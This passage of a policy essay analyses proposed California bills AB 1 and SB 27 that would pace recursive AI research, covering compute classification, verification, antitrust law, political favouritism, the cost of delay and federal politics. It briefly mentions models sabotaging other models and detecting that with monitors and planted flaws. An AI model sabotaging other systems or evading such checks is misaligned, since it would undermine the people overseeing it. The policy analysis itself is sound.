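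Computing power is harder because a company has to classify each use. Suppose Heron's developer trains a model to detect sabotage by other models. This reduces risk, but the training methods might also make Heron's successor more capable. The company would prefer to count the work as safety research, which would help it meet a minimum for safety and stay under a cap on research. Computing power used by an agent that serves customers during the day and runs experiments at night is also hard to classify.

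METR dropped a planned check of this kind at Anthropic. SB 27 would give evaluators a standard report to verify every month, which should help, but the state would first have to publish rules for mixed uses. The state could require companies to count any ambiguous use as capabilities research, so that they gain nothing from the ambiguity.

Checking companies abroad is harder still. Large data centres are visible and need a lot of electricity, so a foreign government could look for the biggest training runs, but it couldn't tell from outside whether a data centre was serving customers or running automated researchers. An international limit on automated research would require inspectors or monitoring equipment inside the data centres, while a limit on the number of chips might not.

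### Competition law and political favouritism

Companies could agree to slow down before any law requires it, but the agreement itself might be illegal. American competition law forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and courts usually treat agreements to limit output as illegal without considering whether they had good effects. If Anthropic, OpenAI and Google promised one another not to exceed a certain level of capability, a court might regard this as an agreement to withhold better products from customers.

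A safety motive wouldn't necessarily protect companies from antitrust law. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), a professional society defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous structures. The Supreme Court rejected this defence because it amounted to saying that competition itself was unreasonable. Courts usually treat agreements on technical standards more leniently, so companies would face less legal risk in agreeing on how to test for sabotage than on when to stop improving their models.

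A legal requirement largely avoids the antitrust problem, because each company then obeys the government instead of making a deal with its competitors. A state can sometimes provide this protection too. In *Parker v. Brown* (1943), the Supreme Court allowed a California programme that restricted the supply of raisins, because the federal competition statute didn't apply to the state's own actions. When private companies carry out the restriction, later cases require a clear state policy and active supervision by the state. A speed limit that the Office of Emergency Services set and enforced would fit this exception much better than a private promise that the state merely welcomed.

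Laws can still favour one company over another. Becker says SB 27 would apply to the five fastest-moving laboratories but hasn't named them. A company in fifth place might benefit from falling to sixth. Khanna's plan would focus on four named developers, which is simple now but would become outdated if another company caught up. A threshold based on ability or spending, with regular reviews of which companies meet it, would be fairer.

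The type of limit also affects which companies benefit. Capping the speed of every company's progress would preserve the leader's advantage, while an absolute limit on capability would let the others catch up as the leader waited. Anthropic might benefit from a speed cap and lose from a capability limit, so its support for pacing isn't enough to show which design is best for the public.

Critics often call rules for frontier companies regulatory capture. Mowshowitz replies that AB 1 and SB 27 would put OpenAI, Anthropic and Google at a disadvantage, because the bills' meaningful restrictions apply only to frontier laboratories. This is a good answer to the charge that the bills would crush small competitors. But officials could still abuse the discretion that SB 27 gives them, for instance by finding that the models of a company that criticizes them are advancing dangerously fast while ignoring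 those of a friendlier company. Published criteria, written reasons and a quick appeal to a court would make this harder.

### What delay costs

Slower AI research could also delay treatments that would save lives. In the September essay, Amodei wrote that AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years, and recalled losing his father to a disease that researchers cured a few years later. If a two-year pause delayed those cures by two years, a great many people who might have lived would die.

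The harm from a delay depends on what the government delays. Doctors and biologists could still use a new model during a 14-day wait before it is allowed to work on its successor. With three new models a year, the waits would add up to six weeks, and part of the research would continue with older models. A pause on all advanced development would delay medical uses as well, and could easily last much longer.

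Medical research may also be limited by things that a faster AI can't speed up, such as clinical trials. In that case, the first few months of delay in AI research might delay a cure by much less. The benefit of waiting is equally uncertain, because extra time helps only if people use it to improve safeguards. That is a reason to attach a specific task to every delay, such as having outsiders test the new model or catching a higher share of planted flaws. A company that finished early could go ahead sooner.

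Mowshowitz thinks RSI could be less than a year away and now supports SB 27 despite the risk of mistakes. He wouldn't have supported such a bill a year earlier, because he feared officials would implement it badly or too aggressively. Someone who expected RSI in 2035 could reasonably prefer to start with reporting and prepare the stronger powers more slowly.

### The White House, Congress and California

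President Trump told foreign leaders on November 19, 2026, that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", Bloomberg reported. The administration prefers voluntary commitments such as the Accord. Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January 2027, but the president can veto their bills. An override takes two-thirds of the votes in each chamber, or 290 in the House and 67 in the Senate if every member votes.

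Stanton quotes Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, who expects the administration to veto anything Congress enacts and considers a bipartisan approach unlikely. Shobita Parthasarathy of the University of Michigan is more hopeful because she thinks Republicans have seen the consequences of inaction and may be willing to work with Democrats on safety. A reporting law would probably have a better chance than a ban, but even a modest bill would need the president's signature or a lot of Republican support.

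California could act before Congress does. Bonta says he is not holding his breath for Congress, according to The San Francisco Focal. Assembly Speaker Robert Rivas is a co-author of AB 1, and the state Department of Justice co-sponsors both AB 1 and SB 27. Some employees of the companies that the bills would restrict also support them. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI supports both, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind hopes that Google will too, Mowshowitz reports.

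The bills would still need the signature of the incoming governor, Xavier Becerra, whose position could decide whether California limits the pace of AI research or only improves reporting. The administration's task force on state AI laws could then challenge a signed law in court. AB 1 builds on duties that companies already follow under SB 53. SB 27 would give the task force more grounds for a challenge because it would limit research itself, including research that companies might run in data centres outside California.
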